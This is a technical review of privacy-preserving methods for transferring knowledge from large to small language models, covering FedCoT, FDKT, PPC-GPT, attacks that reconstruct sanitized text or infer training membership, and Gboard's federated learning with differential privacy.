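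The table shows accuracy in per cent with Qwen-14B on the server and Qwen-0.5B for both of the client's small models. CommonsenseQA tests everyday knowledge, OpenBookQA and ARC-Easy test school science, and BoolQ has yes-or-no questions about a passage.

| Model | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA | BoolQ | ARC-Easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model trained on its own data only | 55.7 | 43.4 | 78.4 | 50.3 |
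| Exponential mechanism, $\varepsilon=3$ per token | 57.6 | 50.8 | 79.0 | 52.6 |
| Learned encoder, $\varepsilon=3$ per token | 58.6 | 53.1 | 80.2 | 56.5 |
| Rationales for undisguised questions | 59.3 | 55.1 | 80.5 | 57.6 |
| *Qwen-14B with one example in its prompt* | 80.9 | 82.8 | 85.2 | 80.3 |

On OpenBookQA, rationales for undisguised questions raised accuracy by 11.7 points, and rationales for disguised questions raised it by 7.4 or 9.7 points. Results were similar when LLaMA-3 70B taught Pythia-1.4B. Rationales for disguised questions raised the student's OpenBookQA accuracy from 38.7% to between 41.9% and 43.3%, compared with 46.1% when the questions were not disguised. Pythia students trained with rationales on half of the questions roughly matched or beat students trained on all the questions without rationales.

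It is less clear that the gains came from what the client sent to the server. At $\varepsilon=1$, where the plain mechanism scrambles most of the text, the student still scored 49.2% on OpenBookQA, half of the full gain. Fan and colleagues also measured what share of the words in a rationale appear in the server's rationale for the true question. At $\varepsilon=3$ with the plain mechanism, the decoded rationales overlapped by 42%, 41%, 42% and 46% on the four datasets. Rationales that the small model wrote without help overlapped by 43%, 43%, 52% and 43%. Word overlap is a crude measure, but these figures leave open the possibility that a client could get part of the benefit by having its own small model write the rationales. The published comparisons don't test this.

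### A learned encoder that imitates the mechanism

In the better-scoring version, a small model disguises the text. The client disguises public questions with the exponential mechanism and trains the model to turn each original question into its disguised form. The model also learns to decode rationales. Fan and colleagues argue that tokens differ in how private and how important they are, so one $\varepsilon$ for all of them is unlikely to be the best choice.

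However, the training does not teach the model which tokens are private. Its training examples all come from the mechanism with a single $\varepsilon$, and its loss rewards only imitation. *FedCoT* describes both versions as token-level exponential mechanisms and cites earlier work for the privacy proof, but that proof covers only the mechanism, not a neural network that approximates it. The network may match the mechanism on average over public questions and still copy an unusual word from a private one. If it always outputs its most likely token, the same question always gives the same disguise, and no finite $\varepsilon$ holds. If it samples its output, some finite $\varepsilon$ may hold, but nobody has shown that it is 3.

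On all four datasets, at $\varepsilon=1$, 3 and 5, the server's rationales for disguised questions were closer to the rationales for the true questions under the learned encoder than under the plain mechanism. On ARC-Easy at $\varepsilon=3$, the overlap was 43% with the encoder and 34% with the plain mechanism. The higher overlap helps the student, but it probably also means that more of the question reached the server, so comparing the two versions at the same nominal $\varepsilon$ is unfair to the plain mechanism.

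A client could give the encoder a differential privacy guarantee by clipping the logits from which it samples. If every token's logit stays within a range of width $b$ and the model samples at temperature $T$, sampling each output token is an exponential mechanism with $\varepsilon=2b/T$. The guarantee covers the whole input text, but the total $\varepsilon$ grows with the length of the output.

The learned encoder also needs suitable public data. Fan and colleagues split each dataset's training questions in half and treated one half as public, so the encoder was trained on questions from the same source as the private ones. Its training also used the rationales the server wrote for the undisguised public questions. A hospital with public notes that similar to its own could send them to the server undisguised and train its small model on the rationales.

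### Noisy images instead of noisy words

In *LDPKiT* (Li, Mehta and Lie, 2024), a client adds Laplace noise to each private image once, averages the noisy images in pairs to make many more, and asks a remote classifier to label the averages. The client then trains a local model on the labelled averages. The averaging is post-processing, so it uses no more of the privacy budget.

With 1,500 private images of clothing and a stated $\varepsilon$ of 2, the server labelled only 28.7% of the noisy images correctly, while the local model reached 81.8% accuracy on the clean originals. On slides of human tissue at $\varepsilon=10$, the figures were 28.7% and 82.1%. Using every pair takes about 2.2 million queries, which the researchers estimate would cost \$1 to \$4 with a cheap commercial model.

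The stated $\varepsilon$ probably applies to a single pixel. Two clothing images of 28 by 28 pixels, with values from 0 to 1, can differ by 784 in total, so $\varepsilon=2$ for a whole image would require noise with an average size of 392 on every pixel. The averaged images had a mean squared error of 0.09 against the originals, which is too small for that much noise even if the client clipped the values to the range from 0 to 1. If $\varepsilon=2$ covers one pixel, simple composition gives $\varepsilon=1{,}568$ for the image, the same problem as with tokens.

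Li, Mehta and Lie tried to reconstruct the originals with an image-generating model and failed. Their method has no direct counterpart for text, because averaging two sentences has no obvious meaning.

### Recovering the original words

A composed $\varepsilon$ in the hundreds is only a ceiling on the leak, so researchers also measure what an attacker can recover. Tong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Vulnerability of Text Sanitization*, derived the best possible guess for a token that the exponential mechanism has replaced. An attacker who knows the mechanism and sees the replacement $y$ should choose

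$$\hat x=\arg\max_{x}\;\Pr[y\mid x]\,\Pr[x]$$

where $\Pr[x]$ is how often the token occurs in texts of this kind. In the example with 20 candidates at $\varepsilon=3$, suppose that 40% of the original tokens are "diabetes" and the other 19 words are equally common. If the server receives "gout", its best guess is still "diabetes", and it is right 39% of the time. A better attack also multiplies by the probability of the surrounding disguised words given $x$ and $y$. Tong and colleagues estimated this with a BERT model that they trained on 1,000 similar sentences.

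On film reviews, with a sanitizer called CusText+ at $\varepsilon=4$ per token, the attack recovered 50.3% of the sensitive tokens, against an estimated upper limit of 52.5%. It recovered 47.0% when it considered only the single most likely candidate, which leaves the context no role. As the diabetes example shows, part of this success comes from knowing which words are common, so not all of the 50.3% is leakage from the disguised text. FedCoT's plain mechanism follows the same earlier work as CusText+, and Fan and colleagues do not report testing an attack on their own disguised questions.

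Large language models can restore disguised text without any such calculation. Pang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Reconstruction of Differentially Private Text Sanitization via Large Language Models*, disguised 284 passages from Wikipedia with a method that adds noise to word embeddings, then asked several models for the originals. They counted an attempt as successful if the model restored at least one name, date, place or similar detail that the disguise had removed. At $\varepsilon=12$ per word, Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded on 94.0% of the passages, GPT-4o on 91.2% and LLaMA-3 70B on 82.4%. At small values of $\varepsilon$, the attack had no significant effect.

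These rates are weak evidence about hospital notes, because Pang and colleagues assumed that the models had trained on the passages. One passage described the 2014 Eurovision Song Contest. From a garbled version that still contained "eurovision", "song" and "2014", a model could supply Copenhagen and the previous winner's name from memory. A model cannot recall Mrs A's note in this way unless the note has already leaked. The rates are more relevant to records about public figures or events.

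The same study tested sanitizers that paraphrase a whole passage with clipped and randomised outputs. An attacker had fewer details to restore in these paraphrases, mainly because the sanitizers often left the details in the text. A paraphrase of the Eurovision passage at a temperature of 1.5 kept the city, the singer and the title of the winning song.

### How defenders reply

Meisenbacher and colleagues object that Tong and colleagues tested only two sanitizers of one type and used BERT instead of current language models. They also object that each word had a fixed $\varepsilon$, which gave long texts a much larger total budget than short ones. In their own experiments, they gave every text in a dataset the same total budget. They showed language models three pairs of disguised and original texts and asked them to restore the other disguised texts.

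To measure privacy, they trained classifiers to identify which of ten reviewers wrote a Yelp review. One attacker trained on ordinary reviews, and a better-informed one trained on reviews disguised the same way. The table shows the results for SanText, another sanitizer based on the exponential mechanism, at $\varepsilon=1$ per word on average. The similarity score compares embeddings of the disguised and original reviews, and identical reviews score 1.

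| Review that the attacker sees | Similarity to the original | Authors identified, ordinary attacker | Authors identified, better-informed attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | | 95.0% | |
| Disguised | 0.42 | 43.2% | 82.9% |
| Disguised, then restored by GPT-4o mini | 0.62 | 32.8% | 68.6% |
| Disguised, then restored by Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.59 | 57.6% | 79.2% |

Restoring the text with GPT-4o mini hid the author better than the disguise alone, probably because the model replaced the reviewer's style with its own. When Gemini restored the text, the ordinary attacker did better than on the disguised text. Meisenbacher and colleagues therefore recommend that defenders run such a rewriting step themselves before they release a text, which they can do without weakening the privacy guarantee because of the post-processing property.

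This reply suits people who want to hide who wrote a text, but not a hospital that wants to hide what its notes say about a patient, because both models moved the text closer to its original meaning. The disguise was also weak to begin with, since the better-informed attacker still identified 83% of the authors.

*Protecting User Prompts Via Character-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) describes a method in which the client adds noise to the characters of its prompt and a remote language model repairs the text. The model is meant to recover ordinary words but not sensitive ones. Tests used clinical notes and company emails, with GPT-4o mini and Llama-3.1 8B as the remote models. Summaries of the restored prompts stayed close in meaning to summaries of the originals, even when the models had recovered few of the ordinary words. This keeps the summaries useful, but it also means that the server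 learns the gist of a clinical note, which may be enough to reveal the diagnosis.

### FDKT: sending synthetic examples

The hospital can avoid disguising its notes by sending none of them. In FDKT (federated domain-specific knowledge transfer), by Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Federated Domain-Specific Knowledge Transfer on Large Language Models Using Synthetic Data*, the client sends synthetic text from a generator that it trained with DP-SGD:

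1. The client fine-tunes GPT-2 Large on its labelled records with DP-SGD, at $\varepsilon=8$ and $\delta=10^{-5}$.
2. It gives the generator a label, such as a star rating, and samples a review to match. It repeats this 20,000 times and sends the results to the server.
3. The server groups similar reviews into clusters of about 20. Its large model picks the better half of each cluster and drops reviews that are near-copies or don't match their rating. Li and colleagues kept 7,000.
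4. The large model sees a few of these reviews at a time and writes new ones like them, 30,000 in all.
5. The client trains its small model on the new reviews and its own records, without noise.

The synthetic reviews inherit the generator's guarantee, so the server can use them in any way without weakening it. This guarantee is much stronger than FedCoT's despite the larger $\varepsilon$, because FDKT's $\varepsilon=8$ covers a whole record, while FedCoT's $\varepsilon=3$ covers one token and composes to 90 for a 30-token question. The client should request a fixed number of reviews for each label, because copying the labels from its private records would reintroduce the gap in DistilDP's proof.

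A record-level guarantee still doesn't hide what many records share. One synthetic review, from a generator trained at $\varepsilon=32$, praises a "Dr. David". If that name came from the private reviews, and dozens of patients had mentioned it, the generator could learn it without depending much on any one review. The server was instructed not to copy, but its new reviews include the same text word for word.

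Li and colleagues tested FDKT with 5,000 private records per client. The tasks were predicting the star ratings of Yelp reviews for three kinds of business and classifying news articles by topic. The server ran Llama-3 8B, and the client's small model was T5-Large. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over five runs.

| What the small model trained on, besides the private records | Arts | Health | Shopping | News |
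|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 54.7 | 55.8 | 50.1 | 73.6 |
| The generator's synthetic text | 52.6 | 52.3 | 47.8 | 74.5 |
| Server text written from a description of the task | 60.1 | 54.2 | 53.8 | 87.0 |
| Server text written from the synthetic examples (FDKT) | 62.9 | 56.4 | 56.1 | 87.8 |

FDKT improved on training alone by 8.2 points for arts, 6.1 for shopping and 14.3 for news. The gain of 0.6 for health is well within the variation between runs. The noisy synthetic text hurt performance on all three kinds of review when the client used it directly, so the gains came from the server's filtering and rewriting.

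Most of the gain didn't depend on private information, though. In the third row, the server received only a description of the task and the labels, which reveals nothing private, and FDKT scored only 0.9 to 2.8 points higher. The gap grew to 10 to 14 points when the small model trained on the server's text alone. FDKT's synthetic examples do give the server information about the client's data, but a client that trains on its own records already learns most of it from them.

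The privacy budget made little difference either. On the health reviews, accuracy was 57.3% at $\varepsilon=1$ and 59.0% at $\varepsilon=256$, with no steady trend in between, so a hospital would have little reason to choose $\varepsilon=8$ over the more private $\varepsilon=1$. More server text didn't always help. For shopping, accuracy peaked at 59.5% with 10,000 new reviews and fell to 56.1% with the 30,000 used in the main tests.

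FDKT requires more powerful client hardware than FedCoT. A FedCoT client only does ordinary fine-tuning of models with 0.5 to 1.8 billion parameters, while an FDKT client runs DP-SGD, which is more demanding, on GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) for 100 passes over its data. Li and colleagues used two graphics cards with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and their experiments took about 30 days of GPU time in total. One client would need only a fraction of that time, but the hospital's single modest machine might not have enough memory.

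Both methods finish by training the small model on the raw private records without noise, so a released copy has no differential-privacy guarantee, as with PPC-GPT. With FDKT, the hospital could instead train the small model only on the server's new reviews, which would give it a guarantee of $\varepsilon=8$. In tests of this approach, accuracy fell to between 42% and 52% on the three kinds of review, lower than when the small model was trained on the private records alone.

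## Pruning and distilling on the server, then retraining at the client

PPC-GPT combines disguised text with pruning and distillation on the server. It adds noise only to the text that leaves the client, whereas DPIMP prunes during noisy training on the private records. The figures below come from the February 2025 preprint. Fan and colleagues revised the paper before publishing it that November, so the published figures may differ.

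### One question's path

Suppose the hospital has turned its notes into multiple-choice questions. In one of them, a woman of 45 has a fever and a cough that brings up rust-coloured phlegm, and the possible causes are pneumonia, bronchitis and a rib fracture. The wording in this example is hypothetical, but the steps are those of PPC-GPT:

1. The hospital disguises the question and its choices with the exponential mechanism, at $\varepsilon=3$. The woman might now be 60, with a chill and a throat that brings up rust-coloured paint. The hospital sends this text to the server without the correct answer.
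2. LLaMA-3 70B, the server's large model, writes a new question based on the disguised one. Its prompt asks for a question that fits common knowledge, has one right choice and makes sense without the original. The new question might describe a man with a high temperature and a sharp pain when he breathes in.
3. The model solves the new question three times, and the server discards the question unless all three answers agree.
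4. The model writes a short rationale for the answer, for example that infected lungs cause fever and make breathing painful. The server repeats steps 2 to 4 until it has eight synthetic questions for each private one.
5. The server runs the synthetic questions through the model it wants to compress, LLaMA-2 7B or OPT-6.7B. It scores each layer and removes the layers with the lowest scores.
6. The server trains the pruned model to produce both the answers and the rationales, with the same two-part loss as in FedCoT.
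7. The hospital receives the pruned model and retrains it on the original questions and their correct answers, without noise.

Step 3 checks only whether the large model is consistent. If the model makes the same mistake three times, the question passes, and step 4 produces a rationale for the wrong answer.

### Choosing layers by Block Influence

The score in step 5 is Block Influence, which Men, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ShortGPT*, proposed for removing whole layers from language models. For layer $i$ it is

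$$\mathrm{BI}_i=1-\mathbb E_{X,t}\left[\frac{X_{i,t}^{\top}X_{i+1,t}}{\lVert X_{i,t}\rVert_2\,\lVert X_{i+1,t}\rVert_2}\right]$$

where $X_{i,t}$ is the vector that represents token $t$ when it enters the layer, and $X_{i+1,t}$ is the vector that comes out. The fraction is their cosine similarity, averaged over all tokens in a set of sample texts. If a layer turns $(3,4)$ into $(4,3)$, the similarity is $24/25$ and the score is 0.04. If it turns $(3,4)$ into $(6,8)$, the score is 0, because cosine similarity ignores length. A layer's output has the same dimensions as its input, so an engineer can delete a low-scoring layer and connect its neighbours directly.

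Men and colleagues removed 27.1% of LLaMA-2 7B's parameters, about nine of its 32 layers, without retraining. The model kept 86% of its average score over 13 tests. Its scores on two reading tests barely changed, but its score for summarising news fell from 19.4 to 0.7.

Fan and colleagues compute the score twice, once for the question with its answer and once for the question with its rationale, and add the two:

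$$\mathrm{BI}_i=\mathrm{BI}_{\text{label},i}+\mathrm{BI}_{\text{rationale},i}$$

Suppose layer 20 scores 0.04 on answers and 0.09 on rationales, while layer 25 scores 0.06 and 0.05. The totals are 0.13 and 0.11, so the server removes layer 25 first. If it used only the answer scores, it would remove layer 20 first. The experiments do not show whether adding the rationale score improves the choice.

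Block Influence may not be better than the much simpler rule of removing the last layers. In *Reassessing Layer Pruning in LLMs*, Lu, Cheng and colleagues (2024) removed a quarter of the layers from each of four language models and then retrained them with LoRA. Removing the last layers gave a higher average accuracy over eight tests than Block Influence for all four models. The gap was largest for Llama-3.1 8B, at 52.7% against 40.8%. On OpenBookQA and ARC-Easy, which Fan and colleagues also used, each rule gave higher accuracy for two of the four models.

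Fan and colleagues compared the same two rules, Block Influence and removing the last layers, in PPC-GPT. For LLaMA-2, both gave 79.9% on OpenBookQA, and Block Influence led by 0.3 points on ARC-Easy. For OPT, Block Influence led by 3.8 points on OpenBookQA and 5.6 points on ARC-Easy. Removing the last layers requires no data, so using the disguised questions barely improved the pruning of LLaMA-2.

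### Accuracy after pruning

The table shows accuracy in per cent at $\varepsilon=3$. Every model except the unpruned ones has had about 30% of its parameters removed. ARC-Challenge contains harder science questions than ARC-Easy, and FiQA-SA tests how well a model classifies the sentiment of financial text. All the methods end with noise-free training on the private data.

| Model | Method | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | FiQA-SA |
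|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | Unpruned | 81.6 | 80.3 | 82.9 | 60.0 | 68.9 |
| | Pruned using the private data | 77.6 | 77.9 | 79.7 | 54.0 | 71.1 |
| | Pruned using text from a DP-trained generator | 77.9 | 74.7 | 79.2 | 47.1 | 70.9 |
| | PPC-GPT | 78.3 | 79.9 | 84.2 | 62.2 | 72.7 |
| OPT-6.7B | Unpruned | 75.4 | 60.0 | 65.8 | 31.4 | 70.0 |
| | Pruned using the private data | 47.4 | 36.5 | 40.2 | 27.6 | 52.4 |
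| | Pruned using text from a DP-trained generator | 58.7 | 39.7 | 44.5 | 28.6 | 54.5 |
| | PPC-GPT | 65.6 | 52.1 | 57.3 | 36.0 | 64.9 |

PPC-GPT beat the other two pruning methods on every test. With LLaMA-2 it also matched or beat the unpruned model on every test except CommonsenseQA. With OPT it scored 5 to 10 points below the unpruned model on four of the five tests.

The comparison with the unpruned model understates how much pruning reduces accuracy, because that model trained only on the private questions while PPC-GPT also had eight times as many synthetic ones. This may be why removing 30% of LLaMA-2 appeared to improve its accuracy on ARC-Easy. To isolate the effect of pruning, Fan and colleagues would have to train the unpruned model on the synthetic questions too.

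Deeper cuts did much more damage:

| Share of parameters removed | LLaMA-2, OpenBookQA | LLaMA-2, ARC-Easy | OPT, OpenBookQA | OPT, ARC-Easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 79.9 | 84.2 | 52.1 | 57.3 |
| 50% | 74.4 | 76.8 | 36.1 | 38.3 |
| 70% | 35.3 | 37.4 | 30.9 | 33.2 |

Guessing would score about 25% on these tests, so little ability was left after 70% pruning. After 30% pruning, LLaMA-2 still has about 4.9 billion parameters, which may be too many for the hospital's modest machine and is certainly too many for most phones. The experiments also lack a public model that was small from the start. FedCoT's Qwen student, with only 0.5 billion parameters, did about as well on both tests as the pruned OPT, which has roughly ten times as many. The two studies may have trained and tested their models differently, but the hospital should try a small public model before pruning a large one.

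### Where the accuracy comes from

PPC-GPT's lead over pruning with the private data comes almost entirely from step 6, the training on synthetic questions. Without this step, LLaMA-2 scored 77.9% and 79.7%, the same as the model pruned using the private data. That would happen if the private and synthetic questions led to the same choice of layers, because the client would then train the same model on the same records. OPT without this step scored 37.0% and 41.6%, within 1.5 points of the model pruned using the private data.

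Increasing the number of synthetic questions per private question from one to eight raised LLaMA-2's final accuracy by 1.7 points on OpenBookQA and 4.1 on ARC-Easy. The rationales added less than a point for LLaMA-2 but 7 to 9 points for OPT.

The comparison with the DP-trained generator is uneven. That baseline follows *Privacy-Preserving Instructions for Aligning Large Language Models* (Yu, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024), which trained LLaMA generators with 7 and 13 billion parameters on 180,000 real user instructions. To correct the mix of topics, it also sorted the synthetic instructions into clusters and resampled them to match noisy counts of the real instructions in each cluster. For the PPC-GPT comparison, Fan and colleagues used a generator with 1.3 billion parameters and do not mention this correction. They describe using the baseline's synthetic text only to choose layers, whereas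 PPC-GPT also trains on its own synthetic text.

PPC-GPT's generator is 54 times as large as the baseline's, which is partly a legitimate advantage, since few clients could run DP-SGD on a model with 70 billion parameters. But PPC-GPT's $\varepsilon$ covers only a token, whereas the baseline's covers a whole question. In a fairer test, the server's 70-billion-parameter model would rewrite the small generator's text, as in FDKT, and both methods would then train on the result.

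LLaMA-3 70B may also have seen the test questions, because OpenBookQA and ARC have been public since 2018. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) identifies ARC test questions that also appear in public text, some with their answers. Such exposure does not always raise scores. The original LLaMA 65B scored 46.2% on the questions found with answers and 42.9% on the clean ones, but LLaMA 7B scored 30.8% and 36.3%. *ConStat* (2024) compares a model's benchmark score with the score predicted from its results on similar tests, and found no sign that LLaMA-2 7B's ARC score was inflated.

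The generator is a greater concern than the model being pruned. Given a disguised training question, it might write a near-copy of a test question it has memorised, and the pruned model would then train on that copy. This would raise PPC-GPT's scores but not those of the other methods, which do not use the 70-billion-parameter generator. Fan and colleagues do not report comparing the synthetic questions with the test sets. A hospital could not count on such a gain, because its notes are not on the web.

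### Why accuracy barely changes with ε

Fan and colleagues ran PPC-GPT with four privacy budgets and measured accuracy before and after the client's retraining.

| Model and test | Stage | $\varepsilon=1$ | $\varepsilon=3$ | $\varepsilon=5$ | $\varepsilon=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2, OpenBookQA | Server | 65.4 | 67.1 | 67.9 | 69.4 |
| | Client | 79.6 | 79.9 | 80.1 | 79.8 |
| LLaMA-2, ARC-Easy | Server | 78.8 | 80.4 | 79.9 | 79.5 |
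| | Client | 83.1 | 84.2 | 84.4 | 83.4 |
| OPT, OpenBookQA | Server | 35.7 | 36.3 | 36.1 | 38.8 |
| | Client | 50.5 | 52.1 | 52.4 | 53.5 |
| OPT, ARC-Easy | Server | 49.1 | 50.4 | 49.3 | 50.5 |
| | Client | 54.6 | 57.3 | 55.5 | 55.3 |

They conclude that accuracy improves significantly as $\varepsilon$ rises, but the table supports this mainly for OpenBookQA, where the server's version of LLaMA-2 gained 4 points between $\varepsilon=1$ and $\varepsilon=10$. After the client retrained it, the scores differed by only 0.5 points, about the variation between runs.

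The curve is flat mainly because the client's last step, training on the original questions without noise, makes up for most of the performance lost by disguising the text. That step added 14.2 points at $\varepsilon=1$ and 10.4 at $\varepsilon=10$. The result therefore shows that a client with clean data of its own can send the server heavily disguised text with little loss in performance. It doesn't show how much performance would drop if the same data were protected in the finished model.

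The server's scores on ARC-Easy also barely changed with $\varepsilon$, even before the client's retraining. For LLaMA-2, they rose by 0.7 points between $\varepsilon=1$ and $\varepsilon=10$, but by 6.9 points when the server generated eight synthetic questions per private question instead of one. Most of the benefit may come from LLaMA-3 70B's existing knowledge of school science rather than from the private questions. Fan and colleagues could have tested this by giving the model only a description of the task. In the FDKT experiments, text generated from such a description gave results within 3 points of the full method.

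The four budgets also apply to single tokens, so the experiments never tested strong protection for a whole question.

### What the guarantee covers

PPC-GPT limits what the server can learn about each token of a private question. Fan and colleagues define the mechanism as if it disguised a whole dataset, but the methods they cite replace single tokens, so $\varepsilon=3$ almost certainly applies to each token. By post-processing, everything the server makes from the disguised text has the same token-level guarantee. The server still sees how many questions the client sends.

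The finished model has no such guarantee because the client retrains it without noise, so a copy that leaves the hospital could realistically leak information about the training data. In *LoRA-Leak*, Ran, He and colleagues (2025) trained LLaMA-2 7B on 8,000 medical exam questions with LoRA, which PPC-GPT also uses. Their best membership inference attack had an AUC of 0.775 after three passes over the data. After ten passes, the best attacks on LLaMA-2 came close to 1.0.

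Their best attack compares the trained model with the public model it started from, which raised the AUC on the medical questions from 0.689 to 0.775. In PPC-GPT, the client starts from the pruned model that the server sent, which the company has but an outsider doesn't. If the hospital returned the finished model for maintenance, the company would therefore be better placed than an outsider to find out whether Mrs A's question was in the training data.

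### Adding DP-SGD to the last step

Retraining with DP-SGD at the client does not give a strong guarantee by itself, because the server's pruned model already depends on the disguised questions. For a 30-token question, simple composition gives $\varepsilon=90$ for the disguise, so retraining at $\varepsilon=8$ would bring the total to 98. The real risk to patients would probably be much lower, since an outsider sees only a model trained on rewritten questions, but the proof would not show this.

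The results at $\varepsilon=3$ put an upper bound on the accuracy lost to noise. The client can always keep the server's model as it is, so the loss cannot exceed the gain from noise-free retraining. That gain is 12.8 points on OpenBookQA and 3.8 on ARC-Easy for LLaMA-2, and 15.8 and 6.9 for OPT.

The result within this range would depend heavily on the number of records. Suppose the client has 5,000 questions and takes 100 steps of DP-SGD, using all the questions in each step. For a total of $\varepsilon=8$ and $\delta=10^{-5}$, the overall privacy loss $\mu$ (the single-number measure for Gaussian noise) must be about 1.67. Each step with noise scale $\sigma$ contributes $1/\sigma$, so

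$$\frac{\sqrt{100}}{\sigma}=1.67\quad\Rightarrow\quad\sigma\approx 6$$

After division by 5,000, the noise in each coordinate of the average gradient has a standard deviation of $0.0012\,C$, where $C$ is the clipping threshold. If LoRA trains two matrices in each of 22 remaining layers at rank 8, it has about 2.9 million weights. The total length of the noise is then

$$0.0012\,C\times\sqrt{2.9\times10^{6}}\approx 2\,C$$

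The average clipped gradient has norm at most $C$, so the noise would be at least twice as large as the signal in every step. Training can still make progress because the noise partly cancels over many steps and the signal does not. With the hospital's 50,000 notes, the noise would have a norm of only $0.2\,C$.

LoRA keeps the noise manageable because it trains few weights. Lu and colleagues found that training the output layer and the last three layers recovers more accuracy after layer pruning than LoRA does. But in LLaMA-2 7B, those layers have about 740 million weights, so the norm of the noise vector would be 16 times as large as with LoRA. The server could train those layers in step 6, where it adds no noise, and the client could use LoRA in step 7.

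Experiments on similar models suggest that a private last step would keep only part of the gain. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, trained GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles with LoRA and measured the share of correct claims in articles the model wrote. On recent AI topics the model scored 32.9% before this training, 37.7% after training without noise, and 31.6% after training at $\varepsilon=8$. On science topics the gain was 4.0 points without noise and 1.4 at $\varepsilon=8$. *DP-FedLoRA* (2025) reports a larger loss on CRASS, a test of reasoning about hypothetical situations, where private training lowered the score from 40.9% to 25.0%. The client's retraining in PPC-GPT may suffer less if part of its gain comes from learning the question format, which appears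 in every record.

The noise would make the finished model much harder to attack. *In-Context Probing for Membership Inference in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2025) reports that the AUC of attacks on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model trained with LoRA and DP-SGD fell close to 0.5 at $\varepsilon=10$. *Empirical Privacy Variance* (2025) reports training LLaMA-2 7B in the same way, so the method is feasible on the model that PPC-GPT prunes. But models with the same $\varepsilon$ revealed different amounts of private information, so the hospital should also test its own model.

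The hospital could get a strong guarantee for whole records, against both the company and outsiders, if it sent the server only a description of the task. The company's large model would write the synthetic questions from that description, and the server would remove the last layers of LLaMA-2 and retrain the rest. None of this would use the private notes, so the hospital could use its whole privacy budget on DP-SGD in the last step. The flat scores on ARC-Easy suggest that leaving out the disguised questions would reduce accuracy only slightly, at least on subjects the large model already knows, but Fan and colleagues did not test this version.

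## Small models on many users' devices

PPC-GPT and the other single-client methods assume that one organisation holds all the private records. With a phone keyboard that suggests the next word, however, each user's messages stay on that user's phone, and no phone holds enough text to train a good model alone. In federated learning, many devices train one shared model and send a server changes to its weights instead of their data. The model is small from the start, so a large model is used to prepare it before the private training. The privacy unit is usually the user rather than the message, because someone may type the same address in hundreds of messages.

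### One round of training

Google's keyboard, Gboard, is the main public example. Google Research's *Advances in private training for production on-device language models* (2024) dates its proof of concept for federated learning to 2017 and its first formal differential-privacy guarantees to 2022. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy*, describe models with 2.4 to 6.4 million parameters, depending on the size of the vocabulary. One round of training works as follows:

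1. The server sends the current model to several thousand phones.
2. Each phone $i$ trains the model on its user's text and computes the update $\Delta_i$, the difference between the new weights and the ones it received.
3. The phone scales its update down to length $C$ if it is longer.
4. The phones send their updates through secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only the sum.
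5. The server adds Gaussian noise to the sum, divides by the number of phones $m$ and uses the result to change the model.

The result of step 5 is

$$\tilde\Delta=\frac1m\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Delta_i\,\min\big(1,\;C/\lVert\Delta_i\rVert_2\big)+\mathcal N(0,z^2C^2I)\Big)$$

where $z$ sets the amount of noise. DP-SGD clips the gradient of each example, whereas here the clipping covers everything a phone learned in the round, from ten messages or a thousand. The noise therefore hides a whole device. A person who types on both a phone and a tablet has a guarantee about half as strong.

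In secure aggregation, pairs of phones agree on random numbers that cancel out. If one phone adds 731 to its value and another subtracts 731, the server can read neither value, but their sum is correct. Without this step, the server would see each phone's updates, and updates from many rounds can reveal far more than a single snapshot. *HE-OFT* (Kanpak, Sav and Küpçü, 2026) cites a membership inference attack that found 25.3% of members at a false positive rate of 0.1% when it combined a client's updates from many rounds, but only 0.18% from a single snapshot.

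The server still sees the exact sum, and users have to trust it to add the noise. In *Private Federated Learning in Gboard*, Zhang, Ramage and colleagues (2023) suggest that future features may rely more on trusted execution environments, hardware that shields a computation from the machine's owner.

### Why phones need a different kind of noise

The privacy analysis of DP-SGD relies on random sampling, but Google can't sample phones at random because a phone joins a round only when it is charging and on an unmetered network. Xu and colleagues therefore use DP-FTRL (differentially private follow-the-regularized-leader), which doesn't need random sampling.

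DP-FTRL adds noise to running totals of the updates. If training has eight rounds, the server makes a noisy total for each round, each pair of rounds, each half and all eight. To get the sum of rounds 1 to 7, it adds the totals for rounds 1–4, 5–6 and 7, so the result contains three draws of noise instead of seven. A phone that joined only in round 3 affects four of the totals, and the noise has to hide only those four changes. With 1,024 rounds, it would affect 11.

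The privacy guarantee weakens each time a phone takes part again, so Google puts a timer on each phone that keeps it out of training for two to six days after it joins a round. A large group of users allows long gaps. With a million phones and 6,500 in each round, a phone can go about 153 rounds before it has to take part again.

Larger rounds also allow more noise with about the same accuracy. On more than three Gboard tasks, training with 500 phones and $z=0.54$ gave about the same accuracy as 6,500 phones and $z=7$, because the noise in the average is the same. But the larger round adds 13 times as much noise to the sum of the updates, which hides each phone's update better.

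### The Gboard models of 2023

The table shows six of the next-word models, all trained with 6,500 phones per round and $z=7$. Accuracy is the change in the share of predictions that matched the word the user typed next, measured in live tests against the previous model. Xu and colleagues give the guarantees in zero-concentrated differential privacy, and the $\varepsilon$ values here are converted from those at $\delta=10^{-10}$.

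| Users | Phones, estimated | Rounds | Previous model | Accuracy | $\varepsilon$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 3.2 million | 930 | Word-count statistics | +12.49% | 6.4 |
| Portugal | 0.8 million | 530 | Word-count statistics | +7.82% | 13.7 |
| Spain | 4.2 million | 1,900 | Private neural network | +0.48% | 5.4 |
| Brazil | 16.6 million | 3,600 | Non-private neural network | +0.29% | 6.2 |
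| United States | 13 million | 2,800 | Non-private neural network | +0.11% | 11.2 |
| United States, secure aggregation | 13 million | 1,360 | Non-private neural network | +0.15% | 4.5 |

The large gains in Germany and Portugal came from replacing a simpler kind of model, so they don't show how much accuracy is lost to the noise. The comparisons with non-private networks are a better test of that, and in them the private models were about as accurate. The private models had also trained on public web text first, which may have made up for some of the noise. This pretraining saved about 1,000 training rounds, which lowers $\varepsilon$.

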